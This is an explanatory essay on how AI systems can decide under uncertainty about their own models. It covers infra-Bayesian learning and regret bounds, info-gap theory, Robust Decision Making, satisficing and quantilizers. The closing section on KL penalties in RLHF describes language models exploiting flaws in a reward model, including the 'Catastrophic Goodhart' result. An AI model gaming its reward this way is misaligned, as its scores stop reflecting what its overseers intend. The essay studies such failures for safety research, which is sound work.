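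Designers also have to decide what the set should cover. The valley calculations above treated the utilities as certain. To guard against value errors as well, designers would need to include a range of utilities in the set.

A set of probabilities is easier to get right than a single probability, because the truth only has to lie inside it. Suppose the designers think the river model has between an 80% and a 99% chance of being right. The maxmin rule selects B, which has an expected utility of at least 56 anywhere in that range. If they settle on 99% instead, the system builds A, which has an expected utility of −120 if the true figure is 80%. If 99% is correct, B's expected utility is about 29 units lower than A's.

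## Infra-Bayesianism and learning when the truth is outside the hypotheses

A maxmin agent's guarantee holds only if its set of models contains the true one, and somebody has to choose that set. Infra-Bayesianism, a research programme that Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel launched in 2020, gives the agent many such sets and lets it learn from experience which ones to rely on. Each set can describe a few regularities and leave everything else open, so one of them can be true even if the agent could never describe the world completely. Kosoy and Appel first presented the programme in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, under the names Vanessa and Diffractor.

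### Why an agent cannot model its whole world

As Demski and Garrabrant argued, an agent that is part of the world is too small to hold an exact model of it. The same difficulty arises if the world contains other agents of equal complexity. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* calls this problem irreflexivity and quotes Kosoy's remark that "Bayesian agents have a dogmatic belief that the world has low computational complexity". Such an agent can only use hypotheses that take little computation, so it gives zero probability to the true one, which takes a lot.

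One reader of the essay doubted that a learner always needs to compute its hypotheses. Suppose an unknown function assigns each network either the size of its largest group of points that are all connected to each other, or the size of its largest group with no connections at all. Both are NP-hard to calculate. But a learner that can choose the network can submit one in which all n points are connected to each other. The function returns n in the first case and 1 in the second, so the learner can identify the function with one query. The reply was that such cases are contrived. It seems very unlikely that anyone could find a set of hypotheses that people can write down, that an agent can feasibly learn, and that includes an exact description of the real universe.

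### A bet against a good predictor

In her essay, Brittany Gelb uses a betting game to show how this can hurt a Bayesian. There are two yes-or-no questions, and the four possible pairs of answers are equally likely. In each round, a predictor called Omega chooses which question to ask. Omega knows the answers and can foresee how its opponent will bet. The opponent may bet on yes or no, or decline to bet. A correct bet wins $1.10 and a wrong one loses $1.

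Bob, a Bayesian, assumes that his bet has no effect on the answer and that each answer has a 50% chance of being yes, whichever question Omega asks. He expects to gain 0.5 × 1.10 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.05 dollars a round, so he bets. But his planned bets are correct on both questions only a quarter of the time. In all other cases Omega can ask him a question that he will get wrong, so his average result is

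1/4 × 1.10 − 3/4 × 1 = −0.475.

Ingrid, an infra-Bayesian, also thinks the four pairs of answers are equally likely, but her credal set contains every possible account of how Omega chooses which question to ask. However she plans to bet, in one of these accounts Omega asks a question she will get wrong whenever there is one, so her lowest expected payoff from betting is −0.475. She declines, because declining is worth 0.

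Losing money may not teach Bob to decline the bets. If he always bets on yes, he will see that the answer is no three times in four and may switch to no. Omega will foresee the switch and start asking questions whose answer is yes. To see that he should decline, Bob needs a hypothesis that links his own choice to his chance of being right. Gelb regards this as an odd causal structure to believe in, but it accurately describes a game against a predictor. A Bayesian who considered it could decline too, so the example shows only that leaving out that hypothesis is dangerous.

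Bob could also toss a fair coin after hearing the question and bet on yes if it lands heads. If Omega cannot predict the coin, Bob will be right half the time whatever the question, and will make an average of 5 cents a round. Diffractor and Vanessa deliberately leave out private coins and have their agents choose deterministically, because a real agent's random number generator is also part of the world and may be biased or accessible to others.

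### Averaging over some doubts and assuming the worst about others

Under a single infra-Bayesian hypothesis, the agent values a plan at its lowest expected utility over the credal set, which is called the lower expectation. The agent then averages these values across hypotheses, weighted by a prior, as a Bayesian would. It therefore assumes the worst only about what each hypothesis leaves open.

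This partly answers an earlier objection to the maxmin rule. In the valley example, a hidden geological fault that would cause a loss of 1,000 units under any plan gave all three plans the same worst case, so the rule could not choose between them. Suppose the system instead gives the fault a 5% probability and gives 95% to the hypothesis that its river model has between a 95% and a 99% chance of being right. Under that hypothesis, the lowest values of Plans A, B and C are 45, 59 and 20. Plan A then scores 0.95 × 45 − 0.05 × 1000 = −7.25, Plan B scores 6.05 and Plan C scores −31. The fault lowers every score by the same 50 units, so the system still builds B.

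The designers still have to decide which doubts to give probabilities. If they put the fault and the river model into one credal set, all three plans are again worth −1000. So Soares's objection that the agent's choice can depend on which doubts get probabilities also applies to infra-Bayesianism.

Kosoy assumes the worst inside each hypothesis because doing so produces a guarantee. If the agent can learn its hypotheses and one of them is true, in the long run it will earn at least as much as it could secure under that hypothesis. Suppose the hypothesis is that every second bit in a sequence is zero, with the other bits left open. An agent that has learned this can profit from the zeros without forming beliefs about the other bits.

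A Bayesian can also learn the zeros. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane proved in 2011 that Solomonoff induction learns to predict them even if the other bits follow no computable rule. This result, like Kusum's theorem about repeated bits, covers only prediction, whereas infra-Bayesianism aims at guarantees about actions.

### Updating without abandoning the plan

If an agent with a credal set applies Bayes' rule to each distribution separately, it loses track of how well each one predicted the evidence. For example, it would keep both distributions in the set, without favoring either, even if one had given an observation a probability of 50% and the other had given it 1%.

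The agent could correct this by multiplying each distribution by the probability it gave to the observation. But then the distribution that gave the observation the lowest probability would nearly always look like the worst case. If a plan earns 0.8 in every situation, its value would be 0.4 under one distribution and 0.008 under the other. The second value is so low because it leaves out the 99% of cases in which the agent would have observed something else.

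Infra-Bayesianism keeps track of that missing value. Each member of the set becomes an affine measure, which consists of a probability distribution μ, a scale λ and an offset b. It values a plan with total reward f at

λ × E_μ[f] + b,

and the lower expectation is the smallest such value in the set. At the start, λ is usually 1 and b is 0. When the agent observes an event, it keeps only the part of λμ in which the event happens, and increases b by the value it expected from all the other cases:

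new b = b + λ × E_μ[(1 − L) × f],

where L is 1 if the event happens and 0 otherwise. In the example above, the second distribution's offset becomes 0.99 × 0.8 = 0.792, which brings the plan's value back to 0.8.

The following game, slightly altered from one by Diffractor and Vanessa, shows why this matters for decisions. A fair coin lands, and the agent sees it and says "heads" or "tails". The agent doesn't know which of two worlds it is in and has no probability for either. Its rewards are:

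| Coin and answer | World 1 | World 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Coin heads, agent says heads | 1 | 0.1 |
| Coin heads, agent says tails | 0 | 1 |
| Coin tails, agent says heads | 0 | 0.5 |
| Coin tails, agent says tails | 1 | 0.5 |

If the coin lands tails, saying tails is never worse, so the agent has two sensible plans. If it always matches the coin, it expects 1 in World 1 and 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.3 in World 2. If it always says tails, it expects 0.5 in World 1 and 0.75 in World 2. The second plan has the better worst case, so the agent decides to say tails whatever happens.

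The coin lands heads, which had probability one half in both worlds. An agent that applied Bayes' rule to each world separately would therefore compare only the rewards still available. It would abandon its plan, because saying heads now yields at least 0.1, while saying tails might yield nothing.

With affine measures, both worlds get a scale of 0.5. World 1 has an offset of 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 from the case where the coin lands tails, and World 2 has an offset of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The values are now:

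| Answer after seeing heads | World 1 | World 2 | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 = 1 | 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.25 = 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Tails | 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 = 0.5 | 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 = 0.75 | 0.5 |

These are the values the two plans had before the coin landed, so the agent still says tails, as dynamic consistency requires. A last step rescales the numbers so that earning 0 from here on has value 0 and earning 1 has value 1. This turns 0.3 and 0.5 into 0.1 and 0.5 without changing their order. When the set has only one member, the offset is the same for every option and the rule reduces to ordinary Bayesian updating.

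After seeing heads, the agent still considers what it would have earned on tails. This may seem strange, because by sticking to its plan it risks getting nothing when it could be sure of 0.1. Kosoy answers that Bayes' rule also ties present beliefs to earlier ones, and that designers who judge a learning algorithm from the start want it to carry out the plan that looked best then. This is a good reason for designers who trust their starting point, but it weakens if the agent later discovers that its original hypotheses were badly chosen.

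The rule also mixes beliefs with values, because the offset depends on how much the agent values the outcomes that did not happen. If people later correct the agent's values, it has to recalculate the offsets as well as replace its utilities.

### The first working agent

In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) describe the first implementation of these ideas in a learning agent. They tested it mainly on bandits, problems in which an agent repeatedly picks one of several options, called arms, and receives an uncertain reward. As a check, they first gave the agent a single affine measure, and it behaved exactly like a Bayesian agent in four two-armed bandits.

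In their adversarial bandit, the first arm pays 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. An unknown process chooses both probabilities anew each round. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulls the second arm because its lowest possible probability is higher, 0.4 against 0.3. At worst, the agent's expected reward in a round is 0.3 less than the better arm would give, which happens when the first arm's probability is 0.7 and the second's is 0.4. For an agent that always pulled the first arm, the shortfall could reach 0.5.

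This result follows from the payoffs, and the comparison favored the infra-Bayesian agent because each Bayesian agent in the test was certain of one extreme combination of probabilities. Aryal and colleagues point out that a Bayesian who thought all the allowed combinations equally likely would also choose the second arm. The infra-Bayesian agent learns nothing here either, since it would keep pulling the second arm even if the first paid more for years. That policy is sensible if an opponent is setting a trap, but it loses reward if the first arm is simply better.

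The second test was Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor has already guessed what the agent will choose. The agent may take an opaque box alone or together with a transparent box that holds $1. The opaque box holds $10 if the predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. If the predictor is right with probability α, taking only the opaque box earns 10α on average and taking both earns 10(1 − α) + 1. Taking only the opaque box is therefore better when α is above 0.55, and the agent chose correctly both above and below that value.

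The agent knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy in advance, so it had nothing to learn and no Knightian uncertainty to handle. It succeeded because it compared whole policies and accounted for how each would affect the prediction. An expected utility maximizer that did this would make the same choices. The test therefore shows that the software can represent a predictor, but it is not evidence for assuming the worst.

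The theory represents predictors with its own method, called the Nirvana trick. For a perfect predictor, the agent's set contains one world in which the prediction was "one box" and another in which it was "both". The agent receives an infinite reward if its action contradicts the prediction, so the worst case is always a world in which the predictor was right. Taking one box gives a reward of either 10 or infinity, and taking both gives either infinity or 1. The worst cases are 10 and 1, so the agent takes one box.

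### What caution cost in the experiments

The most informative experiment had two arms that gave a reward of 1 with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and the agent did not know which was which. In a risky world, but not in a safe one, the 0.7 arm also had a small chance of giving a reward of −1000. The infra-Bayesian agent did not assign a probability to being in a risky world, while the Bayesian agents had a prior for it. Regret here is measured against the best policy for someone who knows the true world.

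| Share of worlds that were risky | Agent | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian with a correct prior | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian with a prior of 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Greedy Bayesian with a correct prior | 1.5% | 0.4 |

A greedy agent always takes the action that currently looks best. Aryal and colleagues also tried Thompson sampling, in which the agent acts on a hypothesis drawn at random from its beliefs. With the wrong prior, a catastrophe still occurred in 64.5% of runs.

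The infra-Bayesian agent avoided the disaster without an estimate of how common risky worlds were. Its designers did have to include the trap among its hypotheses, and the prior that misled the Bayesian was an extreme choice. The regret figures imply runs of 100 pulls and a 1% chance of catastrophe each time an agent pulls the trapped arm. An agent that pulls that arm loses 10 units on average, compared with the 0.4 units it gives up by choosing the worse arm. A Bayesian that has identified the better arm will still avoid it if it puts the probability of a risky world above 4%. A prior of 10% would have made it cautious, even though the true figure was 99%.

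Caution sharply reduced the infra-Bayesian agent's reward when most worlds were safe. Its median regret of 39.6 corresponds to pulling the worse arm 99 times out of 100, so it earned about 30 units when it could have earned about 70. The median doesn't reflect the rare disasters that the Bayesian agent risks, but caution still does worse on average when they are included. An agent that always pulled the better arm would lose about 960 units in the 1% of worlds that are risky, or 9.6 on average over all worlds. An agent that always pulled the worse arm would lose about 39.6 on average, roughly four times as much.

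Aryal and colleagues describe their agent as a proof of concept. It handles only problems with a few possible outcomes, a small set of hypotheses, and no states for its actions to change. Its regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds, so it does not get closer to the best policy with experience.

### How quickly an infra-Bayesian agent can learn

Kosoy and her co-authors have proved much better rates of learning, but for a different kind of regret. Let V* be the highest average reward per round that the agent could guarantee if it knew which hypothesis was true. After T rounds, its regret is

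T × V* − (the total reward it expects to earn).

In the adversarial bandit above, V* is 0.4. An agent that always pulls the second arm has no regret in this sense, even if the first arm would have given 0.3 more reward in every round. The proofs therefore show that the agent will approach a guaranteed minimum, but not that it will find the best action in the actual world. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, justify the weaker standard by citing a family of robust Markov decision processes where regret against the best action in hindsight grows exponentially with episode length.

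The guarantee becomes more useful when several hypotheses are true at once, because the agent is then guaranteed to approach the highest of their minimums. Suppose the agent also considers the hypothesis that the first arm always pays with a probability of at least 0.6. If that is true, an agent with low regret will eventually earn about 0.6 or more per round. The agent in the experiment stayed with the second arm because it had no such hypothesis.

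Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, treats the problem as a game in which the agent picks an arm and an adversary picks a distribution from that arm's credal set. The agent doesn't know these sets at first, but it knows a family of hypotheses about them that includes the correct one. When linear equations define the sets, the total regret of Kosoy's algorithm grows with the square root of the number of rounds, apart from logarithmic factors. Playing a hundred times as many rounds therefore leads to about ten times the total regret, or about a tenth of the average regret per round.

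The bound also depends on the angle at which a hypothesis's equations cut the boundary of the set of all probability distributions, a quantity that does not appear in the theory of ordinary bandits. When this angle is small, a small mistake about the equations can greatly change what the adversary can do, and the bound gets worse.

Appel and Kosoy improved this result and extended it to tasks with several steps. For bandits, they replaced a factor of Z² in the bound with Z, where Z is the number of dimensions of the hypothesis space. For a robust Markov decision process with S states, A actions and T episodes of H steps each, their regret grows no faster than about

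H × √(S³ × A × T),

provided that the rewards meet a condition on their total per episode. The best earlier bound grew with T^(2/3). Over a million episodes, that factor is 10,000, while the square root is 1,000.

Their method resembles a prediction market. Each hypothesis has an imaginary bettor, who makes money if the hypothesis is true and the market's forecasts conflict with it. The market sets its forecasts to keep the bettors' total wealth constant. No bettor can therefore keep winning for long, so the forecasts must come to agree with every true hypothesis.

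A forecast can agree with a true hypothesis and still be wrong. If an arm gives a reward of 0.8, the hypothesis that it gives at least 0.7 is true, and a forecast of 0.9 agrees with that hypothesis but is too high. Appel and Kosoy therefore add a pessimistic bettor, who profits whenever the market's forecast of the reward is too high.

The paper lists a household robot that can predict objects well but not people as one possible application. A hypothesis can give exact probabilities for how a cup will move but only a range of probabilities for what the cup's owner will do next. However, the paper's algorithms may need an impractical amount of computation.

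Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, found a case in which a learner can run in polynomial time. In this case, the possible arms form a ball, as do the possible outcomes, the reward is linear, and each hypothesis consists of linear equations that relate the chosen arm to the average outcome. The learner's regret grows with the square root of T, apart from logarithmic factors. No learner can improve on the square root, because the problem includes ordinary linear bandits, for which that limit was already proved.

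A simpler version of their algorithm, whose regret grows with T^(2/3), shows the main idea. The agent plays one arm many times in a row and averages the outcomes to reduce noise. It records the kinds of outcome it has seen, and next chooses the arm with the best worst case according to that record. These worst-case estimates tend to be too optimistic, because the adversary may be able to do worse than the agent has seen. But each time the adversary does something new, the agent expands its record, and this can happen only a limited number of times. If the adversary never uses some of its options, the agent loses nothing by not knowing about them.

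Kosoy and Pathak also show that several small generalizations of this problem are NP-hard, so the case they solved is close to the limit of what an agent can learn quickly. That case is still far simpler than managing a valley's water.

### When none of the useful hypotheses is true

All these bounds require at least one true hypothesis. The hypothesis that anything can happen is always true, but it guarantees nothing. The agent needs hypotheses that are both true and informative, and the bounds don't show how to find them. In *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* (2023), David Matolcsi examined what an agent will do without such hypotheses and concluded that the general guarantees were "pretty weak".

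His argument concerns flaws that do not hurt an agent under its own hypotheses. Suppose an agent loses 3 units on each rainy day and 1 unit on each day it touches a hot stove. It avoids the stove except while rain and sunshine strictly alternate, when it touches the stove every day. Its hypotheses give only a range for the chance of rain each day, and the adversary chooses within that range. If the range prevents the adversary from fully controlling the weather, the pattern will soon break and the flaw will do little harm. If the adversary has full control, it will choose rain every day, because the agent then loses 3 units a day. Alternating the weather to trigger the flaw would make the agent lose an average of only 1.5 + 1 = 2.5 units a day. The agent therefore has low regret under every hypothesis, but it would burn its hand every day in a real place where the weather happened to alternate.

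Ordinary Bayesian learners can have the same flaw, and Matolcsi found that infra-Bayesianism does better in some cases. Suppose it rains every day except on days whose number is divisible by a square larger than 1, such as days 4, 8, 9 and 12. It then rains on about 61% of days. No hypothesis with finitely many states produces this pattern, so a learner limited to such hypotheses could touch the stove whenever it saw the pattern and still have low regret under all of them.

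An infra-Bayesian agent can use the partial hypothesis that every fourth and every ninth day is dry, with the weather on other days unknown. Under this hypothesis, the adversary could make it rain on up to two thirds of days. By following the 61% pattern instead, the adversary gives up about 0.18 units of damage a day, but would gain 1 unit a day if the pattern made the agent touch the stove. An agent that responded to the pattern this way would have high regret under the partial hypothesis, so learning the hypothesis removes the flaw.

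The protection works only when the agent's hypotheses explain most of the good things that happen to it. One proposed fix is to add hypotheses that limit the average harm from everything else, but Matolcsi could not find a version that worked. A limit on the average over a fixed number of days fails if good and bad spells keep getting longer, and an agent can't test a limit on its lifetime average until most of its lifetime is over.

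Learning also requires that the agent be able to recover from early mistakes. Suppose that in one world the first action leads to permanent happiness and any other action to permanent misery, and in a second world the reverse is true. No policy does well in both, because the agent cannot find out which world it is in before it acts. Matolcsi notes that neither classical nor infra-Bayesian learning theory has a good account of what to do about such traps. The regret bounds published since his essay guarantee faster learning but still require that mistakes be recoverable, which is a serious restriction for an AI system that could flood a valley.

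### The monotonicity objection

Matolcsi has also argued that an infra-Bayesian agent may act as if no event had negative value. This principle, called monotonicity, first appeared in infra-Bayesian physicalism, an extension of the theory. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) explains that in this extension, whether something exists depends on whether the universe runs a particular computation anywhere, in any way. The agent values the computations that the universe runs, wherever they happen, and does not treat itself as special.

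Matolcsi's version of the argument needs two assumptions. The first is that each additional exact copy of an experience matters less. Many people find this plausible for simulations. If a computer simulates someone suffering and runs every step twice as a check, this hardly seems twice as bad as running it once. The second is that the agent has Knightian uncertainty about what the unobserved parts of the universe contain, with no limit on how much suffering might already exist there.

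Suppose the agent can give a child an ice cream worth 1 unit, but only by creating a person who will suffer terribly. The badness of n identical copies of this suffering is 1,000 × √n, so the first copy costs 1,000 units. In the worst case, however, the universe already contains a million copies. One more adds only

1,000 × (√1,000,001 − √1,000,000) ≈ 0.5.

The worst case contains no hidden copies of the child enjoying the ice cream, because those would be good. So the ice cream keeps its full value of 1, and the agent creates the suffering person. With more hidden copies of the suffering person, the penalty for creating another would be even closer to zero.

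Kosoy accepts that monotonicity conflicts with human preferences and considers this a serious problem. She replies that monotonicity follows only from uncertainty that allows the universe to be simulating anything at all, not from infra-Bayesianism in general. Infra-Bayesian physicalism assumes this uncertainty because it gives hypotheses convenient mathematical properties when the agent moves to a more detailed description of the world. She suspects that learning requires these properties, but nobody has shown this. She also stresses that she is proposing research directions and does not want anyone to build a powerful autonomous AI on these assumptions now.

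This reply limits the objection, since an agent that counts every copy fully, or has good evidence about what the rest of the universe contains, would not reason this way. Matolcsi still thinks the problem points to a weakness in a theory that treats good and bad possibilities so differently. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* offers new definitions that remove the monotonicity requirement, which it calls the earlier version's biggest limitation. If those definitions work as intended, physicalist agents can have utility functions that count suffering as bad. The designers would still have to limit what the agent assumes about places it cannot observe, because the ice cream calculation depends on that assumption and on how the agent counts copies.

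## The case for aiming below the maximum

If an agent's scores may be wrong, its highest-scoring option is suspect, because extreme scores often come from errors. A Bayesian agent corrects the scores and then picks the highest. Some researchers think the agent should instead stop short of the maximum. One proposal is to set a standard for an acceptable result and look for the safest way to meet it. Another is to keep the agent close to a base policy, a pattern of behaviour that people already trust.

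The economist Herbert Simon introduced the first approach in the 1950s and called it satisficing. His satisficer looks at options one at a time and takes the first that meets the standard. This saves effort but isn't safe in itself. Suppose the valley's water system accepts any plan with an expected utility of at least 50. If the system is 99% confident in its river model, Plan A scores 89 and Plan B scores 59.8. Both qualify, so the system may well build A, which floods the valley if the model is wrong. To be safe, an agent also needs a way to compare the acceptable options.

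### Info-gap theory

The engineer Yakov Ben-Haim compares them by how much error each can absorb. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, accepts Smith and Winkler's account of why the best-looking option disappoints, but asks where an agent would get the probabilities for their Bayesian correction. His own method, info-gap theory, uses an estimate ṽ of each option's value, a scale s for how uncertain that estimate is, and the lowest acceptable value q. If the error has size h, the true value v can lie anywhere between ṽ − hs and ṽ + hs. An option's robustness is the largest error at which even the worst of these values is acceptable:

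ĥ = max { h : min v ≥ q }.

The worst value is ṽ − hs. Setting it equal to q gives

ĥ = (ṽ − q) / s,

or zero if this is negative. The agent chooses the option with the highest ĥ.

Suppose the valley system estimates the values of Plans A, B and C at 90, 60 and 20, with uncertainty scales of 30, 10 and 1.

| Lowest acceptable value | Robustness of A | Robustness of B | Robustness of C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
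| 0 | 3 | 6 | 20 | C |
| 30 | 2 | 3 | 0 | B |
| 60 | 1 | 0 | 0 | A |

Plan B has no robustness at a standard of 60, its estimated value, because it would fall short if that estimate were even slightly too high. The table also shows that a higher standard can make the agent take more risk. Designers who insist on 60 units will get the plan with the most uncertain estimate, since no other plan has any margin.

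The rule uses no probabilities, but Ben-Haim looks for cases in which the more robust option is also more likely to succeed. For example, this happens when the errors are normally distributed and each scale is the standard deviation. If the standard is 30, Plan B succeeds 99.9% of the time and Plan A 97.7%. This agreement depends on the scales and on the shape of the error distribution. If Plan A also has a 5% chance of causing a flood, it cannot succeed more than 95% of the time, however robust it is.

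The operations researcher Moshe Sniedovich has argued that info-gap is only a local version of the maxmin rule. Info-gap can be written as a maxmin rule using a game in which the agent picks a plan and an error size h, and an opponent then picks the worst value within that error. The agent earns h if the plan still gives an acceptable result and nothing otherwise, so the most it can guarantee itself with a given plan is ĥ.

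The rule is local because it starts at the estimate, works outwards and stops at the first failure. Suppose the estimated flow of a river is 100. One scheme fails only at flows between 120 and 122, where a turbine shakes. A second scheme works between 75 and 125 and fails everywhere else. The first scheme has a robustness of 20 and the second has a robustness of 25, so an info-gap agent picks the second, although the first works at almost any flow.

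Ben-Haim replies that a maxmin agent must decide in advance how large the errors can be, while an info-gap agent sets no limit on them and needs only a standard. In the valley, a maxmin agent would choose A if it allowed for errors up to size 1, B for errors up to 2, and C for errors up to 5. The difference matters in practice because the valley's managers may have a better idea of how much water they need than of how wrong their model is. But his reply doesn't resolve the objection that the info-gap rule is local. Robustness near the estimate means little if the estimate is far from the truth, and Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso (2011), in *What Makes A Good Decision?*, recommend the rule for use when estimates are poor.

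### Robust Decision Making

Robust Decision Making, which Robert Lempert and colleagues developed at the research organisation RAND around 2000, covers a wider range of possibilities. Analysts run a computer model many times under different assumptions and look for policies that do reasonably well in most of the resulting futures. *Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022) describes how David Robalino and Lempert used it in 2000 to study whether governments should add subsidies for energy-efficient technology to a carbon tax.

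Robalino and Lempert simulated an economy whose members differ and decide how much energy to use. They compared a tax, a subsidy and both together. They knew some inputs well, such as the amount of carbon dioxide in the air before industrialisation, but had only a range for others. A search program selected 1,611 combinations of inputs to represent the plausible futures. The researchers then varied the five inputs that mattered most to the decision, held the others at their averages, and calculated each policy's regret in every scenario.

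They found that the combined policy could beat the tax alone if people's preferences differed and either new technologies became cheaper with wider use or people learned about them by adopting them. They also mapped how the choice depended on the probability of severe climate damage and the probability that the economy had these learning and scale effects. The combined policy was preferable when both probabilities were moderate or high, so a government could use this result without agreeing on exact figures for either.

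In the last step, analysts search the full range of inputs for cases where the favoured policy fails, then revise the policy or the scenarios. BSPS's *Institutional Decision-Making Heuristics* describes how planners of a flood wall could use a first round of results to think of new designs and test them. This may be the method's greatest strength, since it can uncover options and dangers that nobody had listed, although it will miss any danger that the computer model can't produce.

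Lempert and colleagues write that the method "does not determine the best strategy" and only reduces a problem to a few trade-offs. But they also recommend satisficing as a criterion for choosing under deep uncertainty, and Mogensen and Thorstad examine whether satisficing is a good criterion.

### Approval voting among probabilities

Mogensen and Thorstad worry that the best policy under a best-guess probability distribution may be disastrous under others that fit the evidence equally well. The maxmin rule avoids this, but they think it gives too much weight to the most pessimistic distribution. They interpret robust satisficing as choosing the option whose expected utility is acceptable under the largest share of the plausible distributions.

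An older rule, Martin Starr's domain criterion, favours the option that is *best* under the largest share of the probability assignments being considered. It can disagree with robust satisficing. Suppose the valley system's confidence in its river model could be anywhere from 95% to 99%. Plan A is the best plan over about 68% of this range, so Starr's rule selects it. If 50 units is acceptable, A is acceptable over 89% of the range and B over all of it, so a robust satisficer builds B. If the standard is raised to 59.5 units, A is acceptable over 67% of the range and B over only 38%, so the satisficer builds A.

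Mogensen and Thorstad defend satisficing by treating each distribution as a voter. Starr's rule is then like an election where each voter picks one favourite. Suppose 60% of voters prefer a mix of tax and subsidy and 40% prefer a tax alone. If two versions of the mix are on the ballot, its supporters may split 30–30, and the tax wins. Satisficing is like approval voting, where people vote for every option they find acceptable, so most supporters of one mix will also vote for the other. This is a good argument against counting first places, but it works only if the standard is low enough for voters to approve of more than their favourite.

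The harder objection is that a "share of the distributions" looks like a probability. To say that A is acceptable over 89% of the range, the valley system has to give every percentage point of confidence equal weight. If that weighting is justified, the system could use it to average over the range and maximise expected utility. Mogensen and Thorstad reply that weights on a set of distributions are probabilities only if exactly one of those distributions is correct. On one view of vague evidence, no single distribution is correct, and the whole set correctly describes what the agent should believe. They admit that this reply may not persuade everyone. It also fails for the more common form of Robust Decision Making, which counts futures instead of distributions, because exactly one future will happen.

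They also point out that these methods have no track record over the long periods they are meant for. The case for satisficing therefore rests mainly on intuitions about what is reasonable.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a different way to hold an agent back, called the quantilizer. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced her idea, gives the example of an agent that is told to make money on the stock market and doesn't care whether it causes a crash. A quantilizer starts with a base policy, such as the actions a human trader might take and their probabilities. It ranks these actions by expected utility and picks one at random from the top fraction q, in proportion to the base probabilities.

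This limits the harm the agent can do even if nobody knows which actions are harmful. Let P₀(a) be the base policy's probability of action a, and c(a) ≥ 0 the harm that the utility function leaves out. A quantilizer keeps a share q of the base policy's probability and rescales it to add up to 1, so it takes any action with probability at most P₀(a)/q. Its expected harm is therefore

Σ P(a) × c(a) ≤ Σ [P₀(a)/q] × c(a) = (1/q) × (expected harm of the base policy).

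If q is 0.1 and the base policy's expected harm is 0.001, the quantilizer's expected harm is at most 0.01. A maximiser has no such limit, since it may choose a harmful action every time.

The earlier example of the faulty irrigation gauge shows the benefit. When the schedules it wildly overrated, one in 1,000, were worthless, the manager who picked the highest of 10,000 readings got nothing. If he instead picks at random from the top tenth, 99% of his candidates are good schedules, and his average result is about 9.4 out of a possible 10. Picking from about the top 4.5% gives the best average, about 9.6. If he narrows the choice to the top thousandth, all his candidates are worthless.

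The guarantee is weak if the base policy is already harmful. If traders already do an expected harm of 0.2, the limit for q = 0.1 is 2, which rules out nothing when harm is measured as the chance of a disaster, since that cannot exceed 1. The calculation also assumes that the score leaves out only harms, not benefits. Suppose half the base policy's actions have a hidden benefit of 1,000 and the other half a hidden harm of 1,000. The average hidden effect is zero, but a quantilizer might select only from the harmful half. *When to use quantilization* therefore assumes that designers may have left penalties out of the score, but not penalties for mistakes that the people who demonstrated the task often make. If this holds and the designers know nothing else about the penalties, no other method can guarantee a better result.

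Repeated choices weaken the limit. Suppose a disaster requires three unusual steps, and the base policy takes each one 10% of the time, so it takes all three once in 1,000 tries. An agent that quantilizes with q = 0.1 at every step could take all three with certainty. This raises the limit from 10 times the base policy's harm to 1/q³, or 1,000, times. The agent could instead rank whole sequences of actions and sample once from the top tenth, which restores the factor of 10 but leaves it much less able to improve each step. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to repeated choices, on the assumption that the costs at different times are independent. It gives a polynomial-time algorithm, so in this setting quantilizing is not fundamentally harder than ordinary optimisation.

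The same factor that limits harm also limits success. If one in a million of the base policy's ideas would cure a disease, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 has at most a 1 in 100,000 chance of finding a cure on each try. Making q small enough to find a cure reliably would allow a millionfold increase in harm. Taylor's method suits tasks that people already do fairly well, where doing somewhat better is enough.

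### Penalties in trained models

Developers of language models have long used a softer version of this idea. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a reward model learns from people's ratings to score responses, and training then raises the language model's average score. Since the reward model makes mistakes, developers subtract a penalty for departing from the base policy π₀, usually the language model as it was before this stage. Training maximises

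E_π[U] − β × KL(π ‖ π₀),

where U is the score, KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence and β is the strength of the penalty. As *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) explains, the best policy multiplies the base probability of each response x by e^(U(x)/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1.

A quantilizer can multiply a response's probability by at most 1/q, but training with a KL penalty has no such limit. Suppose one response in 1,000 exploits a flaw in the reward model, all the others score 0, and the penalty's weight β is 2. The trained model gives that response 13% of the time if it scores 10, and 96% of the time if it scores 20.

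*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that heavy-tailed errors in the score can defeat the penalty completely. The paper writes the score as U = V + X, where V is the true value and X is the error. X is heavy-tailed if the chance of an error above t falls more slowly than any exponential as t grows. The paper proves that, when X is heavy-tailed, some policies achieve an arbitrarily high average score with an arbitrarily small divergence.

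Suppose the chance that a response's score exceeds a large number t is 1/t³. Under the base policy, a score above a million has a probability of 10⁻¹⁸. A new policy raises that probability to one in 10,000 and otherwise behaves as before. Its average score rises by about 100 or more, but its divergence is only about

10⁻⁴ × log(10⁻⁴ / 10⁻¹⁸) ≈ 0.003.

With a larger t, the same gain requires an even smaller change to the policy. The new policy matches the old one 9,999 times out of 10,000, so the average of V barely changes if V is light-tailed.

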